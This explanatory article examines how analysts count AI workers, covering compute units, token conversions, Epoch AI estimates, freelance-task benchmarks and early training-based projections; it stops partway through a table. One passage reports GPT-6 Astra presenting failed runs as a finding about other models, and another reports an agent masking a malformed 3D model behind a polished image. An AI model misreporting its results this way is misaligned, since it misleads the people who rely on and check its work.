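# How many AI workers could run at once, and what that means for forecasts of AI

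## What is being counted, and why the number matters

A count of AI workers is an estimate of how many copies of an AI system could work at the same time, or of how much human labour their work would amount to. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write prose, produce software and operate other programs. A company with one capable model can run as many copies of it as it has chips for, whereas a person with a rare skill can do only one job at a time. Published counts range from about a hundred thousand to billions, in large part because they count different things.

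### The units

Training produces a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the trained model to do work. A developer trains a given version once, but every copy needs computing power for inference for as long as it works. The same chips can usually do either job. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, bases his expectation of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" on this reuse. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it.

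Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so a larger model usually needs more computation per token.

An agent is one continuously running session of a model that works on a task with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses this definition and calculates that two more years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models. One agent may do more or less work than one person.

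Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit to track the hardware of the large developers. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares a chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. By that measure, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The unit covers only arithmetic, but an agent with a long history of work also needs a lot of fast memory and fast links between chips. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, Jason Li reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Two sets of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore support quite different numbers of agents.

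### The basic division

Most counts of AI workers come down to one division:

number of AI workers = available computing power ÷ computing power that one worker needs

The same calculation can be done in tokens, by dividing the tokens a fleet can produce in a day by the tokens in one worker's day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, or 44 per cent of its fleet at the time, and the rest for training and experiments. Chips that serve a model reach only a fraction of their rated speed (Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 per cent), so the inference chips could perform around 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. After a second calculation from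 ChatGPT's message traffic, Epoch AI settled on about 19 trillion.

To estimate how many tokens one worker needs per day, Epoch AI assumed a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which comes to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives roughly 80 million workers. Epoch AI did not adopt that answer, because a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. When it also considered how many tokens GPT-5 spent on software tasks that take people a known time, its central estimate fell to 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Both calculations used the same hardware, and most of the difference came from the assumption about how many tokens one worker needs.

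Those 7 million were human-equivalent workers. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given task as one full-time person, and the equivalence holds only for that task. GPT-5 could not do everything an employee does, however many chips OpenAI gave it, so Epoch AI warned against reading the figure as 7 million jobs. An expert-level system meets a higher standard, because it can do a specialist's whole job, or a stated set of its tasks, as well as a good professional. A count of expert-level workers in a field that AI has not yet mastered is the number of copies that would fit on the chips if such a system existed and each copy needed a certain amount of computing power.

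### Ceiling, running count and effective labour

The division gives a hardware ceiling, the largest number of agents that the available chips could run at once. This ceiling depends on how fast each agent must run. Many agents share one computer system, and as the operator adds agents, the system's total output rises but each agent slows down. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a hardware benchmark, therefore sets a speed and finds the largest number of agents that a system can sustain at it. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speeds were 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. The same system can run more agents at 20 tokens a second than at 180, so a ceiling is incomplete without a stated speed.

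The hardware ceiling is also not a close measure of how much work gets done. A small insurer might rent ten chips to run AI agents that assess storm damage claims. If each chip can serve 20 agents at the pace the firm wants, the ceiling is 200 agents.

The running count is the number of agents at work at a given time. On an ordinary weekday morning it is only 60, because too few claims have arrived to occupy more and the firm has so far allowed agents in only one of its three claims departments.

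Of these 60, ten are assessing claims that another agent already has open. Twenty more are waiting for a manager to approve a payment or for a customer to send photographs. The other 30 are making progress, but staff send back some of their assessments, and together they do about as much as 24 human assessors. Effective labour is the work the running agents get done after losses to duplication, waiting and coordination, and here it equals the work of about 24 full-time assessors.

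The insurer could truthfully give the size of its AI workforce as 200 (the ceiling), 60 (the running count) or 24 (effective labour). Doubling its chips would raise only the ceiling, to 400. Opening the other two departments to agents would raise the running count. A shared register of open claims would raise effective labour without adding any agents.

Customers might notice little of this. Suppose every large claim needs a surveyor to visit the house, and the firm employs two surveyors. The visit is a bottleneck task, meaning that other work depends on it and adding AI workers can't speed it up. The agents' finished files then pile up waiting for a visit, and the firm settles large claims at about the old rate.

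Outsiders can estimate the maximum number of AI workers from chip sales and power supplies, but a count of those actually running usually has to come from inside an organisation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports one such internal figure: as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Some of the agents' work may have been duplicated or discarded, so the ratio is not evidence that the organisation's research output had grown to nearly seven times what its staff would produce alone.

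### Why the size of the number matters

A few thousand expert-level systems would change little in the wider economy, even if each were excellent, but a hundred million would change much more, provided there was work for them and they could do it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employed and unemployed full- and part-time workers*, counted 133.4 million full-time workers in the United States in 2024, so a hundred million human-equivalent workers would equal about three quarters of that workforce.

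Whether a number is large also depends on the field. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so a few thousand more experts could make a great difference. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If they needed a thousand times as much, the same chips would support the equivalent of thousands of researchers, roughly the number of people already doing the work.

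### Capability, deployment and effect

How much these counts matter depends on the kind of forecast. A capability forecast predicts when an AI system will first be able to do a task. One copy in a laboratory is enough to settle it, so the number of copies that could run elsewhere is irrelevant. A deployment forecast predicts how much of that task AI systems will be doing by a given date, which depends on the running count. An effect forecast predicts the resulting changes in output, wages or national security. It requires an estimate of effective labour and some account of the bottleneck tasks around it.

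*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, likewise distinguishes between a capability existing, being put into use and starting to transform society. In its example, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major impact on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because the researcher is forecasting a capability and the economist is forecasting an effect.

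The length of the gaps between these stages is much harder to establish. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They take the later date to include economic deployment. But elsewhere in the review they use the same 69-year difference to show how strongly a question's wording affects the answer, so it would be unwise to read it as a measurement of how long deployment takes.

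In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which Sarma and colleagues offer as a reason not to expect the old delays to recur. That is a good reason to expect fast access, since software spreads over networks that already exist. But the electricity figure is the time from first adoption to higher productivity, and the ChatGPT figure covers only the time from release to widespread use. A technology could spread very quickly and still take a long time to raise productivity.

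### The dispute over absorption

One view is that the most important fact about AI is how easily software can be copied. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but once one copy of a model can do an expert's job, every suitable chip can run another. Running copies on all those chips would create a workforce the size of a country's, perhaps within months. The opposing view is that organisations and economies cannot absorb workers that quickly. Firms have to find tasks for them, give them access to records and check their work, and much of the economy depends on factories, clinical trials and legal procedures that take time however many AI workers there are.

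Amodei only partly agrees with the first side, although the datacentre full of geniuses is his phrase. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in early 2026, Amodei described two fast exponentials, one for what models can do and one for their spread through the economy. He expected "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He was confident that the capability would arrive within a few years but much less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, which could be one year later, perhaps two, and at a stretch five. The timing matters because a company must order its data centres a year or two ahead, and Amodei thought that buying for the wrong year could bankrupt it.

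Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model cannot do the job. He argued that an AI system should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer who has vetted one copy can have as many more as it likes. Yet firms hire people all the time, despite the trouble. On this argument, if they are slow to use AI, the more likely reason is that it lacks something human employees have, such as the ability to learn on the job.

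This objection affects how to interpret an unused chip. The imaginary insurer leaves 140 of its 200 places empty. If the reason is an unfinished security review, only the forecast of deployment should change, not the forecast of what the agents can do. But if the agents keep mishandling the harder claims, they lack the necessary capability, and reorganising the firm will not fill those places. From outside the firm, the two cases look the same. Amodei's account fits products such as coding assistants, which he said start-ups adopt many months sooner than large enterprises do, although both can buy the same model. Patel's account fits the tasks he had tried to give to models himself, where nothing prevented adoption and he still hired people.

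In most fields, deploying AI later does not change when it becomes capable of the work. AI research is the exception, because AI workers in that field help build their successors. If Chan and colleagues are right that a larger automated workforce could speed up AI progress, then anything that keeps automated researchers idle or makes their work redundant also delays the capabilities they would have produced.

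## What counts as one expert-level worker

A day of human work has no natural measure in tokens or arithmetic operations, so anyone who counts AI workers has to choose one. Analysts have tried human writing, reading or thinking speed, the brain's computation, the number of tokens a model uses on tasks that take people a known time, and elapsed time. These measures can give worker counts that differ by a factor of a thousand or more for the same chips.

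### Words per minute

People type about 52 words a minute and read about 238. Over eight hours without a pause, that comes to roughly 33,000 tokens typed or 152,000 read. Typing speed is a poor guide to a day's work, because a programmer who writes ten good lines of code in a morning has usually spent most of that time deciding what they should be. Using it underestimates the tokens each worker needs, and so overestimates how many workers could run at once.

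Epoch AI used thinking speed for this reason, and put it at 380 words a minute. But much thought isn't in words, and published figures for the speed of verbal thought vary widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has used 100 tokens a minute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed. That implies 600 words, or 800 tokens, a minute for a person. Aschenbrenner's figure therefore gives eight times as many workers as the *Compute Forecast* figure.

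Even a perfect measurement of thinking speed would not show how useful a model's tokens are, because a model can write 240,000 tokens about a bug without finding it.

### The brain's computation

Another approach compares arithmetic instead of language. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Dividing a fleet's operations per second by 10<sup>15</sup> then gives a number of workers. Because the 10<sup>15</sup> figure doesn't depend on any existing model, forecasters can apply it to systems that nobody has built yet.

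Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, though. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, found a range from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, with a median of 10<sup>18</sup>. The chips that OpenAI used for inference in late 2025 could do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day, or 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> a second. That is equivalent to a little over 100,000 brains at Carlsmith's figure, just over 100 at Grace's median, nearly 4 million at the low end of her range, and a tiny fraction of one brain at the high end.

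Carlsmith's figure is a judgement about how much computation would be enough for some program, perhaps one that is very hard to write, and not about how much a particular language model needs. If GPT-5 wrote at 380 words a minute, it would use roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times less than 10<sup>15</sup>. The brain may do a great deal that GPT-5 does not, or it may need more arithmetic for the same result, and we cannot tell which from this comparison.

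### Tokens per task

The most direct method is to count the tokens an AI uses to complete a task and compare that with the time a person takes. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has run AI agents on software tasks for which it knows how long skilled people take. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would therefore need 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

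*Compute as People* uses prices to make a similar conversion. It equates about $80 of model use in METR's study with 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour, which was about half the hourly cost of renting an H100. One H100 could then do the work of two experts on the tasks that models could already complete. Epoch AI's token figures give a similar result. At $10 per million tokens, an hour's task cost between $1 and $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

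This is the best of the conversions because it compares work with work, but it has weaknesses. *Compute as People* relies on METR's figures for successful runs. If a model fails half the time, someone also has to pay for the failed attempts and for identifying them. Prices also include any profit the developer makes, so they are only a rough guide to the computing power used.

The estimate also depends on which tokens an analyst counts. The same essay quotes figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about half a million in each eight-hour run. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, but counting only written tokens leaves out more than 98 per cent of the text the model processed.

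Finally, the tasks come from software, where models are strong. A conversion based on software tasks may be badly wrong for legal or architectural work.

### Hours on the clock

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research on the subject, reports that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Multiplying by 4.2 gives the weekly hours of 139 to 718 million full-time employees, which Li and Bye round to 140 to 700 million.

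The arithmetic is sound, but it counts hours worked rather than work completed. An agent that spends all night retrying a failed login counts for as many hours as one that spends the night repairing a database. Li and Bye warn that their comparison covers only working hours, and that agents can work much faster than people, with varying quality.

The factor of 4.2 is also easy to apply twice. Epoch AI divides a whole day's tokens by the tokens in an eight-hour human day, so its estimate of 7 million workers already includes the hours agents run at night. Adding weekends would multiply that estimate by 1.4, but multiplying it by 4.2 would count the nights again.

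*Compute as People* makes the opposite mistake. It estimates that the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents installed by the end of 2024 could supply 8 million hours of human labour every hour. It compares this with about a billion knowledge workers and concludes that the chips could replace roughly 1 per cent of them. But a billion people who each work 40 hours a week supply only about 240 million hours of labour in an average hour, so by its estimate the chips could replace a little over 3 per cent.

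### The October 2025 estimate in full

Epoch AI applied three of these conversions to OpenAI's fleet. It estimated a supply of about 19 trillion tokens a day by combining a calculation from chips with one from traffic. For the traffic calculation, it started from 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and extrapolated to about 4 billion by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion. As a check, it noted that Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

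The table shows how many workers 19 trillion tokens a day amounts to under each measure. The last row is based on the fleet's computing power instead of its tokens. The typing, reading and 600-words-a-minute figures are included for comparison, and Epoch AI did not use them.

| Measure of one worker | Needed for one worker's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 tokens | 570 million |
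| Reading, 238 words a minute | 152,000 tokens | 125 million |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Thinking, 600 words a minute | 384,000 tokens | 50 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second around the clock | 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI's median of 7 million combines the thinking-speed and task-based methods, but it is close to what the task-based method would give alone. That method's figures of 2.4 and 24 million have a geometric mean of about 7.6 million. In practice, the headline figure therefore reflects how GPT-5 performed on software tasks.

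Epoch AI's article mentions the brain-based answer only as a contrast with earlier work, describing it as "around 500× smaller than our estimate". The printed figures give a ratio of 70 instead (7 million divided by 100,000). Using the 80 million from thinking speed would make the ratio 800, and a ratio of 500 would need a count of 50 million, which the article never gives. The remark may refer to an intermediate result in the calculation, but 70 is the better figure to use.

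Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the two counts use different working days. The brain-based count assumes that each brain computes for 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's human worker thinks for eight. If each brain also computed for only eight hours, the same chips would support about 350,000 workers, just below the 400,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

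### When a token is worth less

The thinking-speed and task-based answers differ because a GPT-5 token did less work than a token of human thought, at least on METR's tasks. A correction makes this explicit. Let *q* be the amount of work in one of the model's tokens, relative to one token of a person's thought. Then:

number of workers = (tokens produced per day × *q*) ÷ tokens in one human day

If *q* is 1, the model's tokens are as good as a person's, and OpenAI's fleet is equivalent to 80 million workers. If *q* is 0.001, the model needs 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work, and the number falls to 80,000.

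The computing power that each worker needs has to be divided by *q*, so that it rises as *q* falls. Multiplying by *q* instead is an easy mistake, and it makes a worse model appear to provide a larger workforce. If *q* is 0.001, the mistake raises the count by a factor of 1,000, and the 80 million workers become 80 billion.

In the task data, GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens where a person is assumed to think 240,000, so *q* was between 0.03 and 0.3 on those tasks. It can be above 1 on other tasks. Epoch AI points out, for example, that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. A single value of *q* for all work is therefore inaccurate, though sometimes useful. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, lets the computing power for each digital worker vary with the task.

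Any conversion between dollars or chips and workers also goes out of date. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper tokens and some from better use of them. A conversion from October 2025 would need a large upward revision by the end of 2026, even if nobody had installed another chip.

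The correction does not work for a task that the model fails no matter how many tokens it uses. For such a task, *q* and the number of workers are both zero.

### More copies or faster copies

The formula treats tokens as interchangeable, whichever agent produces them. Fifty agents that think at a person's speed and one agent that thinks fifty times as fast produce the same number of tokens a day, so by this measure each counts as fifty workers.

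One agent working at about fifty times human speed can do the work of fifty human-speed agents on separate jobs, such as unrelated tax returns, by taking the jobs in turn. But the fifty slower agents cannot match the fast one on a long proof in which every step depends on the one before. The fast agent could finish in about a week a proof that would take a person a year. The slower agents could check one another's steps and try alternatives, but none could begin the second step until one of them had finished the first. Forecasts therefore need a separate figure for serial speed, the pace at which one agent gets through steps that must follow each other.

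AI 2027 projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed. A forecaster could multiply the two numbers and report the result as the thinking of 50 million people. But if nothing outside made them wait, the copies could get through a year's worth of steps that each depend on the one before in a week, which 50 million people could not do.

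Hardware that runs each agent faster can run fewer of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic offers its Claude Fable 5.2 model at 2.5 times the speed for twice the price per token, which he considers a remarkably good deal. A faster agent uses 2.5 times as many tokens an hour, so it costs five times as much to keep running. A budget that supports 100 agents at standard speed therefore supports 20 at the faster speed.

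Suppose a firm has a hundred separate jobs, each of which would take a standard agent 30 days. A hundred standard agents finish them all in 30 days. Twenty fast agents take 12 days per job but need five rounds, so they finish in 60 days. If the firm has only one such job, a fast agent finishes it in 12 days, while a standard agent takes 30 and the other 99 can't help. The prices customers pay may not match hardware costs, but whoever allocates the chips faces a similar choice. Running as many workers as possible is often the wrong choice for urgent or sequential work.

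Epoch AI acknowledges that its October 2025 estimate does not account for how fast the systems run. Its figure of 7 million measures the amount of labour, which could come from 7 million slow agents or far fewer fast ones.

### What "expert-level" adds

Epoch AI asked how many workers OpenAI could deploy "on the tasks that AIs are able to perform today". Such a count can be correct even if no AI system can replace a human worker.

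Suppose people in some trade spend 70% of their time on tasks that a model can do and 30% on tasks it can't. Seven million human-equivalent AI workers could do the first set of tasks for ten million people, who would each still have the other 30% to do. If the two sets of tasks can be separated, employers might reorganise the work so that three million people did only the remaining tasks, but the AI workers would still depend on those people. It would be a mistake to count the AI workers as seven million expert-level workers, because none of them could do the whole job.

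To test whether today's systems meet that standard, it is most useful to compare complete pieces of their work with what a professional would deliver.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance jobs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total or $600 each on average, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications.

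An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product. In one project, the client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of the same ring with a marquise-cut stone. Human evaluators compare the result with the one a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

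*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that at the launch in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Out of 240 projects, the rates for Manus, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 correspond to 6, 38 and 99.

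Some of the increase up to July came from a better setup for the agents. By then each agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results. The rates therefore describe a model together with its tools and budget, which is also what an employer would buy.

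A 41 per cent success rate doesn't make each agent equivalent to two fifths of a freelancer, because the rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across kinds of project. The model might succeed two times in five at every kind, or always at two fifths of the kinds and never at the rest. More copies would help in the first case, since a client could order several attempts and keep the best, but in the second they would add nothing on the projects the model cannot do. The July results suggest that the second description was at least partly true. The Center for AI Safety named transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as work that a skilled person can finish quickly but the models still could not do.

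Keeping the best attempt also requires someone who can recognise it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores matched human scores on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25 per cent. If people have to examine every delivery, their hours must be subtracted from the labour the agents save, and a count of agents doesn't include those hours.

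The July results also weaken the case for the conversion from tokens per task, which measures the work in a task by how long a person takes to complete it. On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Human hours may be a reasonable unit within software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for models, but across freelance work, jobs that take a person the same time can make very different demands on an AI system.

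### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Freelance projects come with a brief and an end point, which much salaried work lacks. Tasks invented for a benchmark can differ from actual work in other ways. Professionals wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and the tasks were refined to make them harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* finds it unclear how much less realistic this made them.

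*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) avoided that problem by using tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The testers gave six models 11 of these tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

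In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues treat that as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do, which someone who did not already understand the experiment could easily have believed.

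In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, although two of them led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor.

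These results come from a few tasks at one small research organisation, and a firm with more routine work might well get better ones. But they show why a forecaster can't count an AI that scores 82 per cent as 0.82 of a worker. An employee who gets four fifths of every report right still needs an expert colleague to find and fix the rest.

AI can also meet the standard on some tasks before others. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The number of copies the chips can run is already a fair measure of the labour available for making such charts. But a thousand more copies of GPT-6 Astra planning and interpreting an experiment might only have produced more reports with the same mistake.

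## Estimates from the computing power used for training

The first people to estimate how many AI workers could run at once knew little about how many chips the AI companies owned. They had estimates of the computation used to train particular models, so they started from those.

The argument has three premises: training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, the computers used for training still exist afterward, and the developer can then use them to run the new model. If all three hold, whoever trains the first expert-level system gets a very large number of expert-level workers almost at once, without buying more chips. By contrast, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that even after someone develops a perfect humanoid robot, it will take years to produce millions of them.

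The first premise is true of today's language models by a wide margin. A large model is trained on trillions of tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. One copy generating ten tokens a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce the ten trillion tokens that a model might be trained on.

### The early estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published one of the first estimates in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He adapted his inputs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system might need. Karnofsky assumed 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train the system and 10<sup>14</sup> a second to run it. The computing power used in training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. He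 concluded that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which he compared to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The computation used for training is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the developer spread it over a year, its machines could run about 300 million copies. To finish in 100 days, it would need faster machines, which could run more than a billion.

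Both inputs were guesses about a system nobody had built. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run it was ten times Karnofsky's, and changing only that input would cut his total to 30 million. But Karnofsky had also assumed an early arrival date, around 2036, and a relatively small training run. He noted that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would have raised the total.

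Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, applied the argument to an existing model a year later. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023) gives his calculation for GPT-4 in a footnote:

1. Training took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Over an assumed four months, that is roughly 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second.
2. Producing one token takes about 10<sup>12</sup> operations. Davidson inferred this from the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, under which a developer gets the most from its computing power by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would pay for a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Running the model takes two operations per parameter.
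3. The training computers could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second.
4. At 10 tokens a second for each task, they could work on 300,000 tasks at once.

The figure of 10 tokens a second comes from Davidson's definition of expert-level AI, in which producing one token is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. Epoch AI later used a similar thinking speed of 380 words a minute. But Davidson's copies work around the clock, while Epoch AI's human worker thinks for eight hours a day. If a day's work is 240,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, the same computers could do the work of about 1.1 million people.

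GPT-4 did not perform at expert level, so 300,000 was the most agents the hardware could run, not a count of expert-level workers. Davidson acknowledged that the computers could not hold 300,000 separate copies of the model in memory. They would not need to, because one copy can serve many tasks at once.

The model's size drops out of this calculation, because a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion. What is left is:

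number of copies = (3 × tokens used in training) ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)

For GPT-4 that is 30 trillion divided by about 105 million, or a little under 300,000. The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, which is often too generous. The estimates grow with each generation because the number of copies rises in proportion to the amount of training text, if the training period stays the same, and doesn't depend on the model's size. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the previous model, which gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

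The first of those could be checked by 2025. A GPT-5 with ten times the parameters would have needed about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per token. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-5 was 100 to 600 billion, or 17 to 100 times less. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would have kept about 22 million copies running at Davidson's 10 tokens a second, seven times his 3 million. This shows that the assumption about model size made his forecast too low, though it isn't a clean test of the argument, because those tokens came from chips that served customers rather than from a reused training cluster.

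devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, made a similar estimate from chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on a cluster of about 24,000. If each can produce 2,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 40, the cluster can run 1.2 million copies. Llama 3 is a much smaller model than GPT-4, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and by the formula above it is the amount of text that matters.

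*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is often grouped with these estimates, although its calculation hardly involves training. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027 (the A100 is the H100's predecessor), each costing about a dollar an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips could run the equivalent of 167 million workers, which Aschenbrenner rounded up to 200 million. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million workers.

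In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. This gives some support to the forecast of chip supply, but the count of AI workers also depends on the figure of 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner called a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

The best-known estimate, from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, has the least arithmetic behind it. Amodei wrote that clusters projected for about 2027 would be large enough to run millions of instances of a powerful model, but he did not give the operations per token or the number of chips. He expected each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed because models could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. For a 500-word page, that is about 60 times human reading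 speed and nearly 30 times typing speed. But the writing speed is only four times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, which is the better comparison for most expert work.

In 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine the country of geniuses as 50 million people. That would be equivalent to 5 million instances working at ten times human speed, or half a million at a hundred times, but he offered the figure as an illustration and did not calculate it.

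### The assumption that matters most

These estimates start from similar amounts of hardware, so most of the disagreement must come from their other assumptions. One way to find out which ones is to change them one at a time while holding the hardware fixed.

Suppose the first expert-level model comes from a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about the largest that Epoch AI has projected to be feasible by 2030. If the run lasts 100 days, the developer must have computers that can do 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. The table shows how many workers those computers could run at 10 tokens a second each. The fourth row uses an estimate of the brain's computing power instead of tokens. The last row instead assumes a supply of 100 million H100-equivalents running at a quarter of their rated speed.

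| Assumption about running cost | Computation needed | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training, at GPT-3's ratio | 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per token | 10,000 |
| Rises with the square root of training, as Davidson assumed | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per token | 28 million |
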